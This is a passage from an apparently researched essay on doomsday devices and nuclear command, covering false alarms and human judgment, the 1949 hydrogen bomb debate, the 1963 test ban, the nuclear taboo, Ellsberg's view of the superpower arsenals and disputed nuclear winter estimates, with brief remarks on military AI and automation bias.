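Meanwhile, armed forces are using AI in more of the work that leads up to a decision. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that militaries have been pushing hard to bring it into surveillance, intelligence and targeting. Around the end of September 2026, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. None of this breaks a promise about nuclear launch, but those promises hardly cover intelligence about an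 enemy's ships, troops and missiles, which also shapes how leaders interpret a nuclear warning.

### What the person adds

The American false alarms of June 1980 are a good test of what people contribute. Early on 3 June, displays at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command showed two missiles heading for the United States, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned the warning centre in Colorado, whose satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack. Another false warning followed three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip in the equipment that sent warning messages to the command posts.

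People stopped the error from going further because they had a second source of information and time to consult it, not because they had better intuition about the numbers on the screen. The displays at different command posts also disagreed, which was a sign that something was wrong. A computer with access to the original sensor data could have made the same comparison. An officer with only the faulty display and strict instructions to act on it would have been much less useful. Podvig, who studied these alarms, concludes that if people assess warnings automatically, "it may not matter if they are in the loop".

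The best-known case on the other side is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system reported American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not pass it on as an attack. Keating observes that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a human in the loop. Podvig accepts the case as an example of an operator acting reasonably, but says the story is more complicated than most people think.

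Podvig's other example is less famous but more informative, because it tested many people at once. In the 1970s the command centre of the Soviet rocket forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Yarynich recorded in his book on nuclear command that only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the command as an error, as Petrov did with his false alarm. If one division's obedience had been enough to launch missiles, the good sense of the others would not have prevented a launch.

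These people all worked in peacetime, when an attack was unlikely and they could telephone others. A Perimeter crew would decide after losing contact with the leadership, with instruments indicating nuclear explosions and probably no other source to consult. The same officer might therefore be much better at catching a mistake in a warning centre than in a sealed bunker.

AI could weaken the check in a different way, by making a conclusion look better supported than it is. In 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in the Straits Times, relays CNN's account, from four anonymous sources, that an analyst had used AI to help prepare the report and had misidentified the cargo. Keating adds that military planes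 were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

People were involved at every stage of that operation. Keating considers it a textbook case of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it has not flagged. CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

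A person in the loop also has to be willing to refuse. Thompson asked Yarynich whether an officer in the bunker would simply launch if the sensors had been triggered and he had a checklist in front of him. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich answered. A strategist who wants certain retaliation would consider this uncertainty a defect, and Kahn's machine would have removed it.

But the doubt weakens deterrence very little. In Schelling's formula, an opponent who stands to lose 1,000 times what he could gain will hold back if the chance of disaster is more than about 0.1%. Suppose officers in the bunker would refuse to launch half the time, whether the attack was real or not. A 50% chance of retaliation is still 500 times that threshold, and the refusals would prevent half of all mistaken launches. This helps explain why the Soviet military could reject an automatic trigger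 without feeling defenceless.

The benefit depends on how often officers refuse to launch. If they follow the checklist 99 times out of 100, they prevent only one mistaken launch in 100, and Podvig is nearly right that a wire would do as well. Armed forces select and train missile crews to carry out valid orders promptly, so the compliance rate among crews who believe their country has just been destroyed could be closer to 99% than to 50%. Exercises can't measure that rate, because the crews know the missiles won't be launched.

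## Moral objections, treaties and secrecy

An officer who refuses to launch acts on a moral objection at the last possible moment. Governments could have acted on one earlier, when they chose which weapons to develop and which treaties to sign. Many officials did object on moral grounds, some in writing. But a norm restrained a government only if the government gave up something it would otherwise have wanted, so it isn't enough to show that someone stated the norm and the weapon never appeared.

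### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Eight of the nine advisers met to consider this, and none endorsed such an effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members were alarmed that the bomb's power had no natural upper limit. Only the difficulty of delivery would restrict it, and a ship could deliver a bomb of almost any size. Six members, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and I.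 I. Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and a weapon that was "almost one of genocide" in its practical effect.

Oppenheimer's group wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, as an example to others. Fermi and Rabi instead wanted the president to tell the world that developing it was ethically wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could very probably detect the preparations or the test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

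The committee's moral objection was to a weapon too large to confine to a military target, not to weapons of mass destruction in general. In the same report, it asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and for a new supply of neutrons, whose possible uses included making radiological warfare agents. The objection was easier to make because the members believed atomic bombs could serve the same purpose as the larger weapon. Oppenheimer's group wrote that reprisals with the existing stockpile would be "comparably effective".

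The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent the advice to President Truman in November along with the views of the five commissioners. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) reported that they had split three to two against going ahead. Lilienthal feared that going ahead would lead much of the world to conclude that the United States was resigned to war. Henry Smyth, who voted with him, pointed out that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it.

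Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, the minority, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international controls and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He also thought that Soviet leaders might put off a war if they knew a single American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

All five agreed that a small number of these bombs, perhaps ten, might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but they had no firm answer yet. As far as officials knew at the time, a modest stock of hydrogen bombs might have come close to being a doomsday device. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue.

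This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that moral revulsion explains the restraint. The government's own experts objected before anyone had built the weapon, and they could point to a substitute and a way of detecting cheating. The government still overrode them because it feared that the other side would get the weapon first. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers had been basically correct.

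Dean had some reason for his fear, however. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, an unconditional renunciation would not have stopped the Soviet bomb. Fermi and Rabi's proposal might not have stopped it either, but it would have shown sooner whether the Soviet Union was willing to make a deal.

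### Commissioner Murray's appeals

Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner by the mid-1950s, spent years trying to stop tests of very large bombs. He first argued that a halt would benefit the United States. In *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (Murray)*, he told President Eisenhower in March 1955 that the United States was far ahead in hydrogen bombs and that a halt to large tests would prolong its lead. He added that the halt would affect the Soviets first, because they would probably hold large tests that autumn, while the Americans had none planned for over a year. He also said it would slow the spread of hydrogen bombs to other countries.

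Eisenhower's staff circulated the proposal and turned it down. Anderson, the president's national security assistant, replied in *Letter From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Anderson)* that the agencies did not think such an offer was in the country's interest "at this time". In October 1956 Murray wrote again, proposing a limit of 100 kilotons on all tests, with inspections. He also asked Eisenhower to consider stopping multi-megaton tests without waiting for an agreement, while greatly speeding up tests of very small weapons.

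In the spring of 1957 he made the moral case publicly in *Life* magazine. He wrote that the civilized tradition had always held that "unlimited and indiscriminate use of force in warfare is unjust", according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's makers. Three weeks after the article appeared, the magazine's owner, Henry Luce, wrote to apologise for it to Strauss, who by then chaired the AEC.

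His appeal to Eisenhower about Strategic Air Command's 60-megaton bomb was also moral. He asked whether the bomb was consistent with moral law on the "moderate and discriminate use of force in warfare" (quoted by Wellerstein). The study that followed rejected this reasoning but still advised against the bomb because it could bring bad publicity.

Morality still played a part, since the publicity would have been bad only because many people outside the government felt roughly as Murray did. Even officials with no moral objection of their own had to reckon with the public's. A norm can restrain a government in this way if the public is likely to find out. The restraint was weak in 1957, since Strategic Air Command kept asking for the bomb.

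Murray's letters also show why the written record is a poor guide to motives. He seems to have been a sincere moral objector, yet he filled his 1955 letter with strategic advantages, presumably because he thought they would persuade a president. Counting the moral arguments in government files would therefore underestimate moral concern. Public statements could also overstate it. In 1961, the White House condemned Khrushchev's giant bomb as "terrorism" while its own laboratories looked into building one.

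### Very large bombs or a test ban

In 1963 the United States had to choose between very large bombs and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A very large bomb can't be tested underground because the surrounding rock wouldn't contain the whole explosion, and radioactive material would escape. Wellerstein points out that a 50-megaton explosion makes a fireball about three miles in radius, while the world's deepest mine is only two and a half miles deep.

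That August, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would prevent the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb, according to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*. He said the country could still build a 50-to-60-megaton bomb for the B-52 without any tests, and could develop a 35-megaton warhead for its largest missile with underground tests alone.

Some officials thought this was a bad bargain. In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed "reasonable doubt" that the treaty met their criteria, in a paper published in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. They warned that without somewhere to explode megaton bombs underground, the country would struggle to improve even weapons of up to 10 megatons. McCone, the director of the CIA, objected in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone* that a test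 ban would preserve the Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons.

McNamara admitted that the Soviet Union led in very large warheads, but he did not think the lead was worth much, because several smaller weapons would destroy more and be harder to defend against. Very large warheads also need huge missiles, which are difficult and expensive to hide, move or protect, so they suit a country that means to strike first better than one that expects to strike second. The United States did give up a weapon by signing the treaty, but its own defense secretary considered that weapon inferior.

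The treaty was also easy to police. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris, and instruments on the ground could pick up the pressure waves from a distant explosion. McNamara told the senators that the United States could almost certainly detect any Soviet test of a size worth conducting. He allowed for one exception, a test at least 20 million miles out in space, but he thought it would take years to prepare and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars per success. The United States was about to launch satellites that could spot an unshielded nuclear explosion ten times farther away than that. The treaty needed no inspections on either side's territory because it did not cover underground tests. Negotiators had failed to agree on a ban that did, largely because they could not settle how many inspections to allow.

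On 20 May 1963 William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, warned Seaborg that the secret American studies could harm negotiations. He also raised the question of their "consistency" with what the president had said about American nuclear weapons. The same day, the White House adviser Kaysen gave Kennedy a background paper for a meeting the next morning. The paper warned that a programme of this size "will not escape public attention", and that preparations already under way might reveal it.

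Kennedy ordered a study on 21 May instead of approving the bomb, and the United States signed the treaty eleven weeks later. The timing suggests that fear of exposure helped delay the bomb when the Pentagon was closest to getting it. That fear may not have been decisive, because Seaborg, who had asked for the study, also had his laboratories' workload to worry about. But Foster's point about consistency was sound, since the American government had publicly denounced the Soviet bomb and would have looked hypocritical if people had learned that it was planning its own.

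The treaty did not change what the military wanted. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted that there was little point in building the proposed bomb straight away, but they still asked the AEC to research very high yields as far as the treaty allowed, so that the country could move quickly if testing resumed. They also did not want the proposed bomb to be the largest available weapon "for the indefinite future".

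Even so, the 1963 test ban treaty is the best evidence in the record that norms mattered. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that world opinion and pressure from allies influenced the American position, along with the state of the Soviet programme and the fear that more countries would get the bomb. Much of that opinion was alarm about fallout rather than specific opposition to 100-megaton bombs, but it helped produce a treaty that made those bombs very hard to develop.

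*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear tests. President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both deny. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that a resumption could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race. A government can plausibly deny a test only if it is small or well hidden, so it could not deny a 50-megaton explosion in the open air. The norm against testing is therefore easiest to enforce for the bombs closest to a doomsday device.

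### The nuclear taboo

The best-known argument that morality restrains nuclear states is about using the weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States fought several wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and Iraq. She argues that a taboo developed, meaning both a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and a habit of not doing so.

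Tannenwald traces this belief through the decisions of successive governments. There was hardly any taboo in 1945. During the Korean War, American officials worried about how the world, and Asia in particular, would react if they dropped another atomic bomb on Asians. By the Gulf War of 1991, most of them found using nuclear weapons close to unthinkable. Some of her best evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a National Security Council meeting that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that it constrained them.

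The historical objection is that American leaders usually had practical reasons as well. In Korea they saw few suitable targets and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union. In 1991 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had his staff study nuclear options against the Iraqi army. He recalled in his memoirs that damaging a single division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of weapons, which confirmed any doubts he had about their practicality. Another political scientist, T. V. Paul, instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders follow mainly to protect their reputations and to avoid setting a precedent. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that using them is taboo.

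Surveys of the American public are another problem for Tannenwald's argument. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could attack their laboratory with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

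For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to consider a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. Just over half preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost half still preferred it when it would kill two million.

Survey respondents don't make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they don't have to face allies, protests or their own advisers. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary people would punish a president for breaking the taboo than against the idea that officials feel bound by it. They also suggest that the norm depends on what else is available. Most people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when something else worked as well, but many stopped caring when the alternative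 was less effective. The General Advisory Committee combined its moral objection with a belief that atomic bombs were an adequate substitute, and McNamara made a similar comparison when he defended the test ban.

Even a very strong taboo on use would not explain why nobody built a doomsday device, because a state can own a weapon for decades without using it. Eight of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons have never used one in war. The distinction matters most for Kahn's machine, whose owner makes no decision about using it after an attack, so the last moral choice is whether to build it and switch it on. A taboo on use might even make that choice easier, since officials can approve a terrible weapon more comfortably if they are confident nobody will ever use it.

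### Banning a whole class of weapon

Governments have twice tried to ban possession of a kind of weapon relevant to doomsday devices. The less successful attempt concerned radiological weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed banning in 1979 at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Both countries had abandoned the weapons more than a decade earlier, yet the talks continued through the 1980s and never produced a treaty. Sweden and others wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations too, and some governments saw little point in banning a weapon nobody had while leaving nuclear arsenals alone.

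Potter and colleagues describe this as a serious effort and would like the United States and Russia to revive it. They worry that without a legal ban, some countries may decide that radiological weapons serve their interests. But the lack of a treaty has made no obvious difference so far. As far as they know, no state has added these weapons to its arsenal or used them in war.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought they added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States had an interest in discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

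The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

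The weapon without a treaty faded away, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme around the weapon it had helped to ban. Treaties don't explain what the United States did, since it had already given up both weapons. The norm led Soviet officials to lie about their programme but not to end it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors could have corrected that belief and caught the Soviet violation.

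The Soviet case also makes it less certain that a doomsday project would have come to light by now. Tens of thousands of people worked on a banned weapon for almost two decades before outsiders had proof, so a much smaller study could stay hidden for longer.

### What secrecy restrained

Secrecy is a weak explanation for restraint because it mostly failed to keep dangerous ideas from rivals. In 1949 the commissioners told Truman that the Russians were familiar with the principles of the hydrogen bomb, which were so well known that a general discussion would give nothing away. The government kept Teller's giant bombs out of public view, but foreign press reports still appeared in May 1960, and Soviet designers later named those reports as part of their inspiration. Wellerstein writes that Sakharov and others immediately tried to work out whether the reports were plausible, and in doing so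 arrived at the scheme they later used for the Tsar Bomba.

This story comes from the designers themselves, who may have wanted to suggest that the idea was foreign. It is still plausible, because a rumour that a rival is working on something can be enough to make competent scientists check whether it is possible. Secrecy is better at hiding how far a project has got than at hiding the idea behind it, as happened with the Soviet tests of radiological weapons.

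Secrecy also weakened restraint by keeping weapons projects from people who would have objected to them. Officials could study a very large bomb without embarrassment as long as few people knew. Secrecy hid objections from the public too. The General Advisory Committee had recommended declassifying enough about the hydrogen bomb for the president to make a public statement, and Smyth wanted an open debate. But the committee's report stayed classified until the 1970s, so Americans arguing about the bomb in 1950 could not read that six of the government's advisers had called it a possible weapon of genocide.

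A doomsday device can't deter anyone unless its owner announces it, and the announcement would expose the owner to the revulsion that secrecy avoids. The Soviet biological programme did not have this problem, because it could be useful in a war without anybody knowing about it beforehand. Nor did Perimeter, because the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if they kept it secret from everyone else. A government that wanted a doomsday device purely to prevent an attack would have to accept the revulsion or, as Khrushchev did with the Tsar Bomba, treat the world's horror as the goal.

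### When norms held

In the cases where governments held back, unlike those where they went ahead, other countries could see a breach, the government had a substitute for the weapon, and its leaders feared embarrassment.

| Case | Would a breach show? | Was there a substitute? | Did leaders fear embarrassment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, US, 1949–50 | Yes, at the first test | Disputed | Not enough to matter | Truman went ahead |
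| 60-megaton bomb, US, 1957 | Probably | Yes, smaller bombs | Yes | Officials advised against it |
| Tsar Bomba, USSR, 1961 | Yes | Yes, smaller bombs | No, Khrushchev wanted attention | Khrushchev went ahead |
| Test ban, US and USSR, 1963 | Yes | Yes, smaller bombs | Yes | Both kept to it |
| Biological weapons, USSR, 1972 | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes, so they hid the programme | The Soviet Union broke the ban |

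The Soviet biological programme shows why visibility matters. Soviet leaders already had an enormous nuclear arsenal and plainly did not want the world to find out about the programme, yet they went ahead because they could expect not to be caught. Visibility did not deter Khrushchev, who wanted everyone to see his bomb. In 1949 the advisers thought atomic bombs were an adequate substitute for the hydrogen bomb, but Dean and those who agreed with him did not want to rely on them if the Soviet Union had a weapon a hundred times more powerful.

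Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially one drawn from those same cases. The effect of having a substitute is also hard to separate from that of military usefulness, because a government that already has a better weapon needs little moral persuasion to give up a worse one. Norms by themselves seem at most to have made it politically harder for a government to be seen with a weapon it only mildly wanted. That difficulty counted against the 60-megaton bomb in 1957 and helped bring about the test ban in 1963.

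A doomsday device meets these conditions fairly well for a superpower, which would have to announce the device, can already deter attack with ordinary nuclear weapons, and would appall its allies. A desperate state of the kind Kahn feared is the most likely to want the device, but norms would restrain it least because it might have no adequate substitute and no reputation left to protect.

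## Arsenals that add up to a doomsday device

In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg argues that the United States and the Soviet Union each built a doomsday device out of thousands of weapons, plans for firing them, and officers with authority to launch. If he is right, deterrence logic, military usefulness and revulsion explain only why no state built one as a single machine.

### Ellsberg's evidence

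Ellsberg uses "doomsday machine" to mean a system of weapons, communications, plans, training and habits that could destroy civilisation and nearly all human life if a war or a false warning set it off. He calls the probability of that destruction "unknowable but possibly high", in a passage that Dupuy quotes in Inference.

Ellsberg's most striking evidence is the Joint Chiefs' own estimate of how many people American war plans would kill. In the spring of 1961, while working for the White House, he drafted a question that went to them in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the United States carried out its plans for general war. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* describes the answer, a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. He then asked about the rest of the world, and the total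 came to about 600 million, a fifth of everyone alive at the time. The additional deaths would have been in Eastern Europe, in neutral countries such as Finland and, depending on the wind, in countries allied with the United States.

American weapons alone would have caused all of these deaths, and Soviet retaliation would have added more. The Joint Chiefs also left out fire, which Ellsberg thinks would have killed more people than anything else.

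The war plan left a president little choice. Burr and Savranskaya report that the first version, SIOP-62, had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. It had 16 options, but they depended on how much warning there was. The first launched every weapon on alert immediately, and the last launched the entire force after 28 hours.

More people could start a nuclear war than the public knew. Ellsberg found that President Eisenhower had authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington, and that the commander in the Pacific had given similar authority to his subordinates. Contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of an average day. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear weapons that American leaders did not know about. The Americans several times put the submarines' commanders in situations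 where they might have fired.

Ellsberg argues that a government trying to deter a decapitation strike would have announced that other officers could retaliate, and neither the American nor the Soviet government did. He concludes from this secrecy that deterring a surprise attack was never an American priority, and that the arsenal's main purpose was to limit the damage from a Soviet response to an American first strike. That conclusion goes too far, because the Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and that system could still reassure Soviet leaders. Dupuy objects that Ellsberg hardly considers whether the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace regardless of what planners intended.

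Ellsberg's main claim, however, depends on what would happen if both countries used their weapons.

### Twenty thousand megatons

When Teller shocked the government's advisers with the 10,000-megaton Sundial in July 1954, the American stockpile had a total yield of about 340 megatons. According to figures the Department of Energy released in 1994, the stockpile had passed 17,000 megatons by 1957 and peaked in 1960 at about 20,500, the equivalent of two Sundials.

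It had divided that yield among about 18,600 weapons averaging 1.1 megatons each. Under the cube-root rule for blast, these weapons could damage roughly 20 times as much ground as two Sundials, provided that their circles did not overlap. (The comparison is rough, because the rule breaks down for an explosion as large as Sundial.)

Even so, by the Joint Chiefs' estimate, four-fifths of humanity would have survived. Ellsberg's case for calling the arsenals doomsday machines therefore rests mainly on an effect the Joint Chiefs had not considered.

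### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress requested, the heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts further fires among the wreckage. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a powerful column of hot air that carries soot upwards.

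Rain and settling soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it absorbs sunlight, which heats the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher. As the soot spreads around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and rainfall patterns change within two weeks. The oceans cool more slowly, but they may stay cold for decades after the soot has cleared. Crops then get less warmth, light and rain, and exporters may stop selling food to countries that rely on imports.

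Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine was supposed to kill only the two enemies, but a nuclear winter would cause famine in countries that had no part in the war. The winter would also reach a country that attacked first, even if no one retaliated. Some researchers call this "self-assured destruction" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

### What the estimates assume

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the first full calculation in *Science* in December 1983. Their simple model left out the oceans, which store heat and would reduce the cooling. Larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing, but according to Ross they still projected catastrophic cooling after a superpower war.

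In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food*. They took the amounts of soot from earlier research and calculated how each would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They assumed international food trade would stop, and counted how many people each country could no longer feed by the end of the second year.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos instead simulated the fire from one 15-kiloton explosion, using a suburban part of Atlanta as the target. They scaled the result up to a war of 100 such explosions between India and Pakistan and found that about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, one twenty-fifth of what the famine study assumed for a war of the same size.

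| Study | Assumed war | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | No oceans to soften the cooling | Land temperatures of −15 to −25°C |
| Xia and colleagues, 2022 | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes of soot; no food trade | 255 million people without food |
| Xia and colleagues, 2022 | US–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes of soot; no food trade | 5.3 billion people without food |
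| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 0.2 million tonnes of soot | Significant global cooling very unlikely |

Robock and Toon objected that the Los Alamos group had chosen an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. The group replied that denser fuel would not have changed its conclusion. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore found that fuel density mattered a great deal. In their model, soot from lightly built areas stayed low in the atmosphere, while soot from densely built areas could rise high enough to cool the planet for several years.

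Researchers largely agree that a great mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. Ross points out that the sceptics tend to work for the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, while most of the scientists who predict severe cooling work at universities or civilian agencies. The laboratories have an obvious interest in the answer, but some of their critics were campaigning against the arms race, so readers can't settle how high soot rises by questioning motives.

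The National Academies committee did not endorse either side. It did no modelling of its own and had no mandate to assess fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people would respond to the damage, the first and last steps in the chain. It also judged that many older studies assumed wars too large for today's arsenals. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the worst case in the famine study.

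A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is now reviewing the same evidence, with fallout included. Its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. One member told The Japan Times he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", but the panel has not published any findings. In November 2026, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the assessment as still under way.

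### Would it be doomsday?

None of the main estimates reaches extinction. In the famine study's worst case, more than a billion people still have enough food, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most. Biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote alongside the 1983 article that human extinction "cannot be excluded", which is much weaker than predicting it. Toon still thinks that famine and social breakdown could kill nearly everyone on the planet, though these deaths are difficult to predict, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford.

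On a strict definition, Ellsberg is wrong to say that the superpowers have doomsday machines. A doomsday device need only kill most of humanity, and under the highest famine estimate about four in five people would die. But that outcome is far from certain, and neither government built its arsenal to cause it.

He may still be right that they created a comparable danger. Suppose the chance of an all-out nuclear war is 1% a year, and such a war has a 10% chance of killing most of humanity. The yearly risk is then 0.1%, the highest at which Kahn's machine would still be worth having in the earlier break-even example. A government could reject the machine because of that risk while accepting the same risk from its arsenal.

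### What the planners knew

The American stockpile reached its greatest yield 23 years before the *Science* article appeared, so its builders could not have considered nuclear winter, but they did know about fallout. Burr and Savranskaya report that radiation from the 1961 war plan would have exceeded limits that the Joint Chiefs themselves had set. Ground-level explosions produce the most local fallout, and the planners tried to minimise them in Eastern Europe, but they kept the plan.

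Soviet analysts may have recognised the danger to the climate first. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former member of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that military analysts had discussed something like nuclear winter years before American scientists wrote about it. Burr and Savranskaya note that he did not mention fires, which are essential to the theory, so the analysts may have had a different mechanism in mind. Tsygichko was also speaking after nuclear winter had become famous, which could have affected his memory.

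Other interviews suggest that Soviet officials took environmental damage seriously. In the early 1980s, Fidel Castro urged the Kremlin to take a harder line against the United States and raised the possibility of nuclear strikes. He stopped after Soviet officials briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. Soviet models of a war in Central Europe predicted that using a fifth of the nuclear weapons there would cause an ecological disaster and make military operations impossible.

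The Soviet stockpile nevertheless kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 40,000 warheads, so ignorance can explain only the start of the build-up.

### Danger in instalments

Teller's advisers could object to Sundial because he presented it as a single bomb with an enormous yield. The arsenals grew through separate decisions, most of which had a reasonable military justification. For example, commanders received authority to launch so that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation. The high command wanted at least a 75% chance of delivering a weapon to each target, and planners raised the average to 85%, which required more weapons.

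Replacing atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs had the largest effect. Ellsberg was dismayed to find that the estimate of Soviet deaths from an American attack had risen tenfold within one year in the 1950s. According to Dupuy, the United States had changed only its bombs and kept the same strategy and targets.

Some steps were harder to defend. Soviet defence industries delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. When officials proposed cutting missile production, the industries objected that the cuts would cause unemployment.

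States can therefore reject a doomsday device and still end up with a similar danger. The same could happen with AI, because companies develop it step by step. The usual restraints apply to the finished device, but officials make decisions about its parts. Each new bomber or missile had a military use, resembled weapons the country already owned, and took up only part of one year's budget. Kahn expected officials to reject a doomsday machine when they reviewed its budget, but they approved funding for the arsenal every year.

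Even though the arsenals grew gradually, some officers had evidently worked out how many people they could kill in total, and carried on planning. Ellsberg had expected the Joint Chiefs to have no estimate of worldwide deaths, but they produced one quickly.

### Using less, or owning less

The best reply to Ellsberg is that governments can use part of an arsenal, bargain over it or cut it. They could do none of this with a machine that either kills everyone or does nothing. The American war plan of 1961 barely allowed for partial use. The next version, SIOP-63, allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, and a president with more choices has a better chance of stopping short of catastrophe. But the enemy has to stop too, and Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long.

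A limited war could also harm countries far from the fighting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a small exchange could disrupt their food, water, power and finance. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports modelling in which such a war damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Unlike Kahn's machine, which would kill everyone, the smallest war in the famine study would still leave more than nine-tenths of humanity alive.

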